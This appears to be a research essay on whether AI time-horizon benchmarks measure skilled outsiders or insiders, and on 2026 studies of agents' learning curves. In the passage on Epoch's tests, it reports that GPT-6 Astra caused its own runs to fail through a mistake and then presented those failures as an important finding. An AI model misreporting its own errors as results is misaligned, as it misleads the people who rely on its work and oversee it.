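The maintainers' times are also rough. All are multiples of five minutes, and Kwa and colleagues say elsewhere that the comments took less than five. If the true time was three minutes, the ratio for that issue rises from 19 to 31, while the extra time rises only from 88 minutes to 90. A maintainer may also have worked out the fix before starting to count the time, for example while writing the issue. These possible errors make the exact ratios unreliable, but they could not plausibly remove a gap of an hour or more on a five-minute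 job.

### A fixed cost or a multiplier

Contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than maintainers, and 80 more on average. These differences vary much less than the ratios. The largest difference is about one and a half times the smallest, while the largest ratio is more than three times the smallest.

We would expect this if an outsider spends a fixed amount of time at the start getting the program running, learning its tools and finding the relevant code, and then works at about a maintainer's speed. If that startup time is 80 minutes, a task that takes an insider eight hours would take an outsider 9 hours 20 minutes, only 1.17 times as long. If outsiders are instead slower by a constant factor, and that factor is 12.4, the geometric mean of the four ratios, the same task would take an outsider 99 hours, or about two and a half working weeks.

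| Assumption about outsiders | 5-minute insider task | 20-minute insider task | 8-hour insider task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 extra minutes | 85 minutes | 100 minutes | 9.3 hours |
| 12.4 times as long | 62 minutes | 248 minutes | 99 hours |
| 70 extra minutes, then 2.1 times as long | 81 minutes | 113 minutes | 18 hours |
| METR's contractors | 81 minutes on average | 113 minutes | not measured |

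The pure multiplier fits badly, overshooting the 20-minute issue by more than two hours, but that doesn't establish that outsiders need a fixed amount of extra time. Three of the four maintainer times are five minutes, so any conclusion from these data about longer tasks depends on one contractor's 113 minutes. The mixed assumption in the third row fits the averages exactly, because a straight line can pass through any two points, and it implies that an eight-hour task takes an outsider more than twice as long. If the contractor on the resampling issue had needed 170 minutes instead of 113, and skilled people often differ by that much on the same task, the same method would give 48 hours, or six times as long.

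A power curve through the same two points is even worse. It absurdly predicts that an outsider would finish the eight-hour task in about four hours, half the insider's time. The data can't rule this out, so our only reason to reject it is what we know about how people work.

A maintainer took 235 minutes on the other half of the split issue, but there is no contractor time for it. An outsider would have needed a little over five hours under a fixed cost and about 49 hours under the multiplier, so a contractor time would have helped a great deal in distinguishing between them.

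The extra time an outsider needs probably grows with the task, because a large repair may touch several parts of a program rather than one, and the outsider has to learn each of them. If an eight-hour task involves four unfamiliar parts that each take 80 minutes to learn, the outsider needs 13 hours 20 minutes, or 1.67 times as long. The new hires at Microsoft showed a related pattern, taking much longer to catch up on the number of files changed than on the number of submissions.

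Context also affects decisions, and wrong decisions waste more time on larger jobs. An outsider who misunderstands what the team wants loses a few minutes on a five-minute fix but can lose a whole afternoon on an eight-hour task, perhaps without finding out until a reviewer rejects the result.

Part of fresh baseliners' slowdown may be proportional to the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of their baseliners and found that people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port, even on tasks designed to need little context. If that share is the same for short and long tasks, someone who needed no reminders would finish in less than three quarters of the time.

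Learning during the task works in the other direction. By the sixth hour, a contractor has run the program many times and knows which files matter, so the later hours probably go almost as fast as they would for an insider. The evidence doesn't support a precise estimate, but the four pairs and what is known about ramp-up are both consistent with a ratio that shrinks as tasks get longer, while the number of extra hours keeps growing.

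METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do eight hours of a high-context professional's daily work. How much this warning matters depends on whether the gap between insiders and outsiders is a fixed amount of time or a multiplier. If outsiders need a fixed 80 minutes more, eight contractor hours correspond to 6 hours 40 minutes for an insider, and the warning hardly matters. If they take 12.4 times as long, eight contractor hours correspond to 39 minutes.

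### Which time predicted the agents' success

Kwa and colleagues also ran three models from 2024 on the six pieces of work, usually five times each. A model's 50% time horizon predicts its score on each issue, but the prediction depends on whether the insider's or the baseliner's time counts as the issue's length. The table below compares these predictions with the models' average scores on the four issues that have both times. The predictions assume that each model's 80% horizon was a fifth of its 50% horizon, which was typical.

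| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from contractors' times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 minutes | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 80% | 33% | 43% |

The contractors' times come much closer for all three models. The match is imperfect, partly because the scores include partial credit and so are not quite success rates. But Kwa and colleagues also judged the models' results reasonably consistent with the contractors' times.

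The averages also hide large differences between jobs. o1 scored 0.875 on the crash, 0.85 on the half issue, and 0 on everything else. No model added the comments to ten files in about 30 attempts, although the contractor produced a usable solution. A contractor's time therefore seems to predict how often agents succeed across several jobs, but not which jobs they will complete. All three models are also far weaker than current ones. For an agent that can read a whole program in a few minutes, lack of context might add much less than 80 minutes' worth of difficulty, and its results would then match the contractors' times less closely.

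Context also helped with reviewing the solutions. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, and contractors took 8. This gap was much smaller than the one for writing solutions, presumably because a reviewer starts with a proposed answer. But the contractors' scores were less consistent, with correlations of 50 to 60% between graders, compared with 88 to 91% for maintainers. Hiring outsiders to check an agent's work would therefore save less than it seems to.

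Review time also limits how much time an agent can save an insider. Suppose an agent succeeds 85% of the time on a fix that takes a maintainer five minutes. The maintainer spends 3.5 minutes reviewing each attempt and has to make the fix in 15% of cases, which adds 0.75 minutes on average. The agent therefore saves 45 seconds, before counting the time it takes to instruct it. The true saving may be somewhat larger, because easy fixes are usually quicker to review than average. The same agent would save over an hour for a manager who has no maintainer available and would otherwise pay a contractor for 81 minutes.

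### Who the human is in time estimates

METR defined "human time" in different ways within its own task suite. The contractors supplied the times for most tasks longer than a minute. For 66 very short tasks, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password, METR timed its own employees, starting the clock after they had read the general instructions. These tasks need no knowledge of a particular project, so the employees had little advantage as insiders. For a set of machine-learning projects, METR fixed the human time at eight hours and set the standard for success at the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. They could use AI tools, which may have raised that standard.

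Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are probably much better than the average software engineer, which shortens the measured times, while their lack of context lengthens them. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 METR note that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would be faster than the baseliners. An insider at a leading laboratory may therefore have both more skill and more context than METR's contractors, and an insider at an ordinary company perhaps only more context.

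SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can resolve real issues from large open-source projects, gives time estimates for someone between an insider and a fresh baseliner. Its annotators estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. They did not have to resolve the issues themselves, and the estimates exclude those first few hours.

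Kwa and colleagues checked some of the estimates by timing their contractors. Four issues that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two that they expected to take one to four hours took between two and three hours. The geometric mean for the short issues was 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.9 minutes estimated from the geometric mean of the range. For the long issues it was 131.6 minutes, only 10% more than the estimated 120.

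This looks like further support for a fixed ramp-up time, and it covers longer tasks than the four pairs do. But guesswork by annotators could produce some of the gap even if the contractors had known the code well. Annotators who guess will put some hard issues in the shortest category, and because nothing can take less than zero minutes, their mistakes there tend to be underestimates. Six issues are too few to separate the two effects.

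The choice of human changed the models' measured abilities considerably. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, using that benchmark's estimates of human time, and 6.4 minutes on METR's own tasks. o1 had a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes compared with 39. Underestimating how long short tasks take humans lowers the horizons of weak models, which succeed mostly on those tasks, and has little effect on stronger ones. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, so the human times can't explain the whole difference.

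### Developers working on their own projects

METR tested insiders in a trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average. The tasks took around two hours each, and METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI tools on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

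The trial compared insiders with and without AI, so it did not measure how much slower an outsider would have been. But it shows that a time horizon based on contractors can be a poor guide to how much an insider gains from AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models the developers used, had a horizon of about an hour when METR measured it against people without context. A model that could help a contractor who would otherwise spend an hour finding the right file may be useless to a developer who already knows where it is. METR found that developers lost more time on tasks they already knew well, and it named their familiarity with the projects as one likely reason for the slowdown, along with the size of the projects and the unreliability of the tools' suggestions.

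AI tools have changed a great deal since then. METR began a new round of the experiment in August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR did not trust these numbers much and thought the real gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, even for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The tasks AI helped with most were therefore the least likely to enter the experiment. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025 and decided to change the study's design.

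The same problem will affect anyone who wants to time insiders. The people with the most context on a project now often use AI for it every day, so it is getting harder to record how long they take without AI.

### Recent tests against an insider's standard

Some newer tests compare agents with the people who do the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks from its own staff's jobs and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. The first round covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have revised or rejected every output if an employee had submitted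 it.

The human in this test is clearly an insider, but the test measures quality and has no working times, so its scores can't be converted into a time horizon. A score of 65% does not mean a model can do 65% of the job or save 65% of the hours, and Hong and colleagues note that models may have met the easier criteria.

Missing context explains only some of the failures. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A careful researcher from any organisation should have caught this mistake. On a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style, which gave it the information an insider would have, but it still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one.

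Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre, so work that falls short of an insider's standard can still match a skilled outsider's.

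There were no passes partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. A test that removes tasks once models can do them will keep showing failures even as models become able to take over more jobs. Grading skilled freelancers on every task with the same criteria would show how much of the models' shortfall a capable person without context would share.

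OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), on how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research, estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model for users.

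"A person" could mean a researcher who knows OpenAI's code or a skilled newcomer. An earlier OpenAI post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), defines an automated "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition specifies the researcher's level of skill but not whether they already know the project.

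The difference is large enough to change what the 46% means. If the hours are an insider's, a three-hour task would take a contractor 4 hours 20 minutes if contractors need a fixed 80 extra minutes, or 37 hours if they take 12.4 times as long, so the same agents' achievement would fall at quite different levels on METR's scale. The times are also estimates, unlike most of METR's contractor times. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, so the 46% applies to work that somebody already thought an agent might be able to do.

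Human help further complicates the comparison. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher who tells the agent that an experiment belongs in another folder, or that a colleague already tried the same idea, gives it context that a fresh baseliner never receives. The agent's success on those tasks is therefore partly due to an insider's help.

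## How agents' measured learning compares with people's

To compare how fast people and agents learn, researchers need whole learning curves, not single times like METR's. In 2026, several groups published such curves for agents that keep something from one attempt to the next. The results seem to conflict. In one test the best agents improve more than the average student, in another they gain almost nothing after the first lesson, and in a third their progress follows a simple formula with hardly any error. Much of the conflict arises because the groups measured different things.

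### What makes two learning curves comparable

Human and agent learning curves need the same unit of experience, because agents make more attempts per hour than people do. ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, uses actions as that unit. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* treats the number of actions a player needs, relative to a human baseline, as a measure of learning efficiency. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better than the median tested person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

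People and agents should also start with similar knowledge, because prior practice flattens a learning curve. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), which compares people and language-model agents over repeated games, leaves out chess and Go for this reason. Both games take so much background knowledge and study that a few rounds would show little learning in agents or in most people.

A learning curve should show how well the learner performs at each point. Some AI benchmarks instead plot the best score so far, which never falls and can rise by luck alone. Suppose an agent that remembers nothing between attempts averages 50 points on a game, and its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Its best score so far will average about 62 after five attempts and 65 after ten, while its expected score on the next attempt stays at 50.

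Picking the best person inflates a score through luck, just as picking the best attempt does. If 25 equally able people play a game and only luck separates them, the highest score will be about two standard deviations above the average. Researchers therefore need to say whether their human baseline is the median player, the best of a group or an expert with years of practice. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that comparisons between people and AI mean little without more rigorous and transparent human baselines, and provide a checklist for reporting them.

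Starting level, learning rate and ceiling need separate comparisons. An agent that goes from 60 to 70 on its second attempt gains half as many points as a person who goes from 20 to 40. But if the maximum score is 100, both have closed a quarter of their initial gap to it, so they have the same relative learning rate and differ only in starting level.

### New games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison so far, using 20 text-based games written for the benchmark, with rules that players have to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not, so common sense is a poor guide. Ten games stay the same from one episode (a complete play of the game) to the next, while the other ten keep their hidden rules but change the characters, objects or layout. Players get ten episodes of each of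 the five hardest games and five of each of the others, and the hardest games count three times as much in the averages. A score of 100 is the proven best result in 14 games and a partial bound or an estimate in the other six.

Each agent played every game in three trials and carried nothing from one trial to the next. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface, without code or AI tools. They earned money for taking part, and the highest scorers earned more.

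In the table below, the best score is a player's highest score in any episode, and the gain is their average score over the last few episodes minus their average over the first few. OpenCode is an open-source harness, and Claude Code is Anthropic's harness.

| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain | Slope per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
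| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Top student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Top three students | 79.1 | 50.1 | 18.9 | 5.54 |
| Top five students | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 without memory | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |

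Top human players reach higher peaks than any agent, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but the lead is only 2.5 points, and they chose the human groups by their best scores. The "top student" is whoever scored highest in a given game, so it can be a different person in each of the 20. The agents' figures are averages over three trials. The average over all students, reported only in an appendix, is 43.6. Every agent setup they tested, including Opus 5 with no memory, beat that average except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

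The table also gives a rough idea of where each curve starts and ends, because the average score should lie about midway between the early and late scores. Opus 5 in Claude Code goes from about 49 to 76, the top students from 43 to 64, and the average student from 26 to 36. If 100 is the ceiling, the agent closes about half of the gap to it, the top students 38% and the average student 14%. The agent therefore starts higher and learns faster than the average student. The top students have a steeper slope than the agent but a smaller gain, so which of them learns faster depends on the measure.

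The average may understate what people can do when they try hard. In one game, where players predict the outputs of a hidden machine, the two best students each ran 57 tests in their first two episodes and at most one in their last two. In one trial of the same game, Opus 5 wrote programs to search for the rules and scored 100 in the last two episodes. The students could not write code, so some of the difference comes from the tools.

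The row without memory is a control. The harness deletes the conversation after each episode, so Opus 5 can't learn from one episode to the next, and any trend in its scores must come from chance or from some episodes being harder than others. Its score fell by 5.1 points, which shows roughly how far a measured gain can be from zero without any learning. Two other models changed by 0.3 and −0.1 points under the same condition. Opus 5's best scores averaged 53.4 although its average score was 36.6, so a high best score isn't evidence of learning either.

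Li and colleagues think the top students reached higher peaks because they tried more varied strategies. In the games that stay the same, consecutive episodes were 54% alike for the top three students and 66% alike for agents. After a drop in score, those students set a new personal best in the next episode 13 out of 39 times (33%), compared with 52 out of 238 (22%) for agents. Even if every attempt were independent, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in eight. The agent figures also combine six ways of handling memory, including one that keeps nothing, and the students were chosen for their high peaks, so they were bound to have set more records.

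When the game's surface changes between episodes, some agents learn much more slowly. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 to 2.23 points per episode, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Weaker systems sometimes remembered which menu position had worked and chose it again after the menu had changed.

Groups of people improved more than groups of language models in a test of teamwork. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares the two over five successive games. When the feedback gave only a direction, human groups needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game, and 78% of their runs showed improvement. How much the language-model groups improved depended heavily on the model and the prompt.

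### A board game and an expert's score

Li and colleagues gave players at most ten short episodes. Epoch AI uses a much longer game, Earthborne Rangers, an obscure board game played mostly with cards. The model repeatedly plays the first five in-game days and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play those five days once.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models' scores stayed about the same over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The expert figure came from one experienced player's account of one recent playthrough. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs, so Epoch was comparing the agents' early attempts with the late part of one person's learning curve. Its rough guess for newcomers was 0 to 8 objectives on the first try.

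Newer models have surpassed that result. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have on average outperformed the median person and occasionally matched the best. According to *Benjamin Ou*, a researcher's profile page on Epoch AI's site, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch has since banned the card because it let players skip much of the strategy the test is meant to cover. The ban makes sense for that purpose, but it also removes something that both Astra and the best person had learned.

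Epoch now gives each model ten playthroughs, tells it that only the last two count, and records the better of those two. To measure learning, it subtracts the score from a separate run in which the model has only two playthroughs and knows that both count. Both scores are the better of two playthroughs, so the luck of taking the higher score roughly cancels out. At the time of an outside audit in July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two to three. Runs of 18 playthroughs did little better than runs of ten, and Epoch stopped doing the longer runs.

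Epoch AI also recruited 15 people from the benchmark makers' networks, some of whom had played the game before, and paid them $30 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out. The others had ten playthroughs, like the agents, but could stop earlier. Their learning score is the better of their last two playthroughs minus the better of their first two, which differs from the agents' measure. They knew that their first attempts would not count, so they could have explored freely at the start, which would make their improvement look larger. Epoch acknowledges this but found nobody in the records who treated the early playthroughs as throwaways. Removing this effect would require a second group of newcomers who know from the start that their first two playthroughs count.

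### One lesson and then a plateau

Epoch's agents gained little from practice beyond ten playthroughs, and agents in a simulated household stopped improving much sooner. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents do simple jobs, such as putting a cup on a table, and then tested them on longer jobs that combined several kinds of simple job. At each step the agent saw a picture and chose from a list of actions, and it had to finish within a few steps of the shortest route.

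Without practice, agents completed 8–10% of the longer jobs. After one simple job, they completed 28–40%. As the number of simple jobs increased from two to six, the success rate rose and fell without a clear trend, whether the agents kept full transcripts or a short summary they had written.

A person would normally make a big first gain followed by smaller ones, but the agents showed no further gains. Using the middle of each range, their failures dropped from 91% to 66% after one practice job. If failures had kept falling as a power of experience, as defects roughly did in the car factory, they would have reached about 37% after six practice jobs. The agents' failure rate stayed far above that. However, a success rate near 34% on at most 100 test jobs has a standard error of about five points or more, so a slow improvement could have gone undetected.

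The single lesson may mainly have taught the agents how the simulation works. In the main experiment, practised agents chose 13–20% fewer actions that were impossible at that point, such as using an object they had not yet reached. One example could be enough to learn which actions are possible, and five more of the same kind might add little. People also lose time on instructions and interfaces in METR's short tasks, and would probably save most of that time after one try. The main results include no human players, so they do not show whether people would have kept improving.

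### Twelve hours on a single task

All of these tests measure improvement between attempts. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, measures improvement within one long task. It has 134 tasks in areas including software, science, optimisation and mathematical proof, and an agent works on each for at least 12 hours. The agent can submit its work repeatedly to a hidden judge and gets feedback. ByteDance's researchers ran five models for about 38,000 hours in total and fitted this curve to each model's average score:

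*S*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + (*m*/*t*)^*β*)

*S*(*t*) is the average of the best scores so far after *t* hours, *M* is the ceiling, *m* is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and *β* sets how steep the rise is. The researchers call this curve a log-sigmoid. Its average R² is 0.998, so on average it accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the averaged scores.

If *x* = *S*/*M* is the share of the ceiling reached, the formula becomes log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) = *β*(log *t* − log *m*). The score is therefore a logistic function of the logarithm of time, the same kind of curve that METR uses to relate success to human working time. The shortfall is 1 − *x* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*m*)^*β*). When *t* is much larger than *m*, this is close to (*t*/*m*)^(−*β*), so late in a task the shortfall shrinks as a power of time, as in the power law of practice. When *β* is 1, the match is exact because the shortfall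 is *m*/(*t* + *m*), a power law with an exponent of 1 and prior practice of *m*.

Claude Opus 4.8 comes close to this case. Its average score was 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four, 49.8 after eight and 51.3 after twelve. A curve with a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 49 minutes and a *β* of 1 stays within half a point of all four scores. As the time doubles from two hours to four and then to eight, the shortfall from 55 drops from 16 points to 9.3 and then to 5.2.

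The resemblance to human practice is limited. *N* in the power law is the number of times a task is repeated, whereas *t* is the number of hours spent on one task that the agent never repeats. The curve is also smooth partly because of averaging, as it is for groups of people, while single tasks show long plateaus and sudden jumps. In one task, an agent rebuilt a published analysis of gravitational waves and submitted 224 versions in 12 hours, and 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

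An R² of 0.998 is also limited evidence for this formula, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. In one of them, the Weibull curve, the shortfall is an exponential of a power of time and eventually shrinks faster than any power, so the scores can't establish that the late shortfall follows a power law. They are better evidence that the averages are predictable, since a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours forecast the rest of the twelve to within one point.

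Because best-so-far scores can rise through luck, ByteDance's researchers checked whether the agents were learning. They gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six fresh two-hour runs from which they kept the best result. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the fresh runs 36.1. The 6.9-point difference is a fair estimate of how much accumulated experience helped, and it is the paper's strongest evidence of learning.

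They also compared how much different models gained in two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points. Matching the starting points makes it less likely that a model scores well only because of what it knew beforehand. The two-hour gain grew about eightfold between OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the researchers estimate that it doubles roughly every three months. These results compare how fast successive models improve within a task, so they don't show whether an agent does its hundredth job better than its first.

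No comparable human learning curve exists for these tasks, because the researchers recorded estimates of how long experts would need, 57.2 hours per task on average, but no human scores along the way. An agent that reaches half its ceiling in under an hour could be learning faster than an expert would, or it could have a lower ceiling.

### Tests that resemble work

Office tasks rarely come with a score after every attempt, and later tasks differ from earlier ones. *AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives an agent the same later test with and without earlier experience. In one part, the agent asks up to 20 questions to explain a mysterious story. It works through seven stories in a row and sees the official solution after each. The hints shrink along the way, and the seventh story has none. In a separate attempt, the agent gets the seventh story with no earlier experience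 and no hints.

Scores fell over the series of stories. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus went from 86 on the first story to 37 on the last, because its growing experience didn't make up for the hints it was losing. But it scored only 24 without the six earlier stories, so they were worth about 12.6 points. Qwen was the only one of the five models whose gain was clearly above zero. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview finished highest, at 44, but had gained only 2.8 points, which could be chance. A manager choosing between them would pick Gemini for the next story, and perhaps Qwen if many more stories were coming.

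Another part shows that the content of the experience can matter more than its amount. The agent tries a computational problem, sees the answer either alone or with an explanation and working code, and then tries the same kind of problem with new inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus got 94% of these right after seeing the explanation and code, and 6% after seeing only the answer. GPT-5.4 got 78% and 34%. This resembles the difference between a colleague who explains a fix and one who only sends the repaired file, although a person would probably do better than 6% on a second attempt at a problem they had half understood.

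In a third part, the agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended one version of the test with a profit of $495, but its running total averaged a loss of $10 because it recovered late. The final balance alone doesn't show whether an agent learned early or late in the year.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to a newcomer's ramp-up. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each made up of five assignments in the same job. In one, an engineer maintaining an old processor design lists the fixes available in newer versions, uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts one of the fixes, checks the design's security and writes notices for customers. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and any it doesn't reach count as failures. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness can keep memories and skills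 from one task to the next.

The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures are consistent with an agent that learns nothing. If it had about a 75% chance of passing each assignment, regardless of what it had done before, it would complete all five in 23% of tasks and pass 45% of assignments overall. The figures could also come from an agent that learns as fast as the assignments get harder. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could start some agents at the fourth assignment with the earlier files but without the earlier experience, which the exam's design allows.

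The exam also compares one submission per assignment with two. An agent that fails its first submission is told which category of requirement it missed and can try again. The second submission raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. Part of that gain comes from having another try, which would also help an agent with no memory.

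### What the agents could keep

The researchers let their agents keep very different things from one attempt to the next.

| Test | What the agent keeps | People in the main results |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-rule games (Li and colleagues) | The session so far, as the harness manages it; some methods keep only lessons or workflows | 21–30 students per game |
| Earthborne Rangers (Epoch AI) | Its own notes, and summaries of earlier text | 13 people with mixed experience |
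| Household jobs (Huang and colleagues) | Full transcripts of practice jobs, or its own short summary | None |
| Day-long tasks (*EdgeBench*) | Files, feedback and session history, within one task only | None; estimates of expert hours |
| Puzzles, computations and vending (Cheng and colleagues) | Solved stories, a taught example, or summaries of the last eight steps | None |
| Professional assignments (*Continual Learning Exam*) | Memories and skills that the harness saves throughout the exam | None |

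Even within one test, changing how an agent keeps its experience can change the learning curve as much as changing the model. In the hidden-rule games, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.5 points in the OpenCode harness and 22.2 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The Chinese model Kimi K3 gained 16.9 points when each new episode began with the full record of the earlier ones, and between 1.8 and 14.8 with methods that condensed the record into lessons, workflows or instructions.

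Condensing experience can turn a single bad result into a general rule. In a game about combining gems, one of the methods recorded that a combination had failed. By the fifth and last episode, its instructions prohibited every combination of that type, including ones the agent had not tested. The agent scored 83 out of a possible 791 in that episode, the same as in the two before it. Full records avoid this mistake because the agent can check what happened, but they fill up the context window. On a set of 42 tasks in ByteDance's test, Opus 4.8 scored about 4 to 6 points higher with a window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) than with 200,000, even though it could save files in both cases.

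In a single playthrough of Earthborne Rangers, the text outgrows the context window several times, and each time the harness replaces it with a summary. The agent loses anything it has not written in its notes or put in the summary. An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined, because it wants to know whether a model will do this unprompted.

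Scores also depend on when summarising starts. In August, Epoch compared a threshold of 250,000 tokens with one near each model's limit. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher at the lower threshold, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal about two and a half to three of the 21 objectives, as much as most of the leading models in October gained from eight more playthroughs.

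## What to expect of an agent that starts every task without context

Most published time horizons describe memoryless agents. People often draw a sceptical conclusion from this, in five steps:

1. Benchmarks record how long skilled outsiders take.
2. Agents also begin each task as outsiders.
3. A good score therefore shows that an agent can do what a capable new hire could do on the first day.
4. People who know a project work much faster than new hires.
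5. The score therefore overstates how much of an established team's work an agent can take over.

METR makes most of these points about its own measurements. How far the conclusion holds depends on how long the work takes and how much context it needs.

### What the benchmark measures

METR's contractors are outsiders, but an insider would have little advantage on most of its tasks. In one task, which takes people 56 minutes, the contractor works out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. Kwa and colleagues designed the tasks this way, so the benchmark measures agents on work where missing context does the least harm. The main exceptions are six repairs to METR's own program.

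METR estimates how long a person would take on most of the longest tasks, partly from similar tasks that people have completed and partly from trial runs that did not follow its rules for baselines. An agent's horizon of a working day or more therefore depends largely on judgements about how much time a skilled outsider would need.

Agents start afresh in METR's tests, but many coding agents no longer do in ordinary use. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that several load instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which people keep alongside a project's code to explain how to work on it. Google's Gemini CLI combines instructions from three levels and keeps a private index of the project, while OpenCode adds a folder's instructions when the agent opens a file there. OpenClaw saves the transcript of every session. A company can therefore choose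 how much context an agent starts with, although an instruction file helps only if someone has written down what the agent needs.

### How closely an agent resembles a new hire

Comparing agents to new hires underestimates the agents' general knowledge. METR's contractors sometimes had to look up tools that the models already knew. Agents also read much faster than people. If a contractor needs 80 extra minutes, and spends 30 of them looking up tools and 30 reading code, an agent may save most of that hour.

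Comparing agents to new hires makes agents look better than they are when the missing information is hard to find. New hires can ask a colleague, and they usually notice when they need to. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of agents' attempts and found that the agents tended to assume they already knew how to do a task. In one task, the instructions mentioned a document that explained how to use a programming interface, but the agents typically guessed first and read it only after an error. Newer models may be better at this. METR's original tasks could not show whether an agent would ask a colleague, because none involved working with anyone else.

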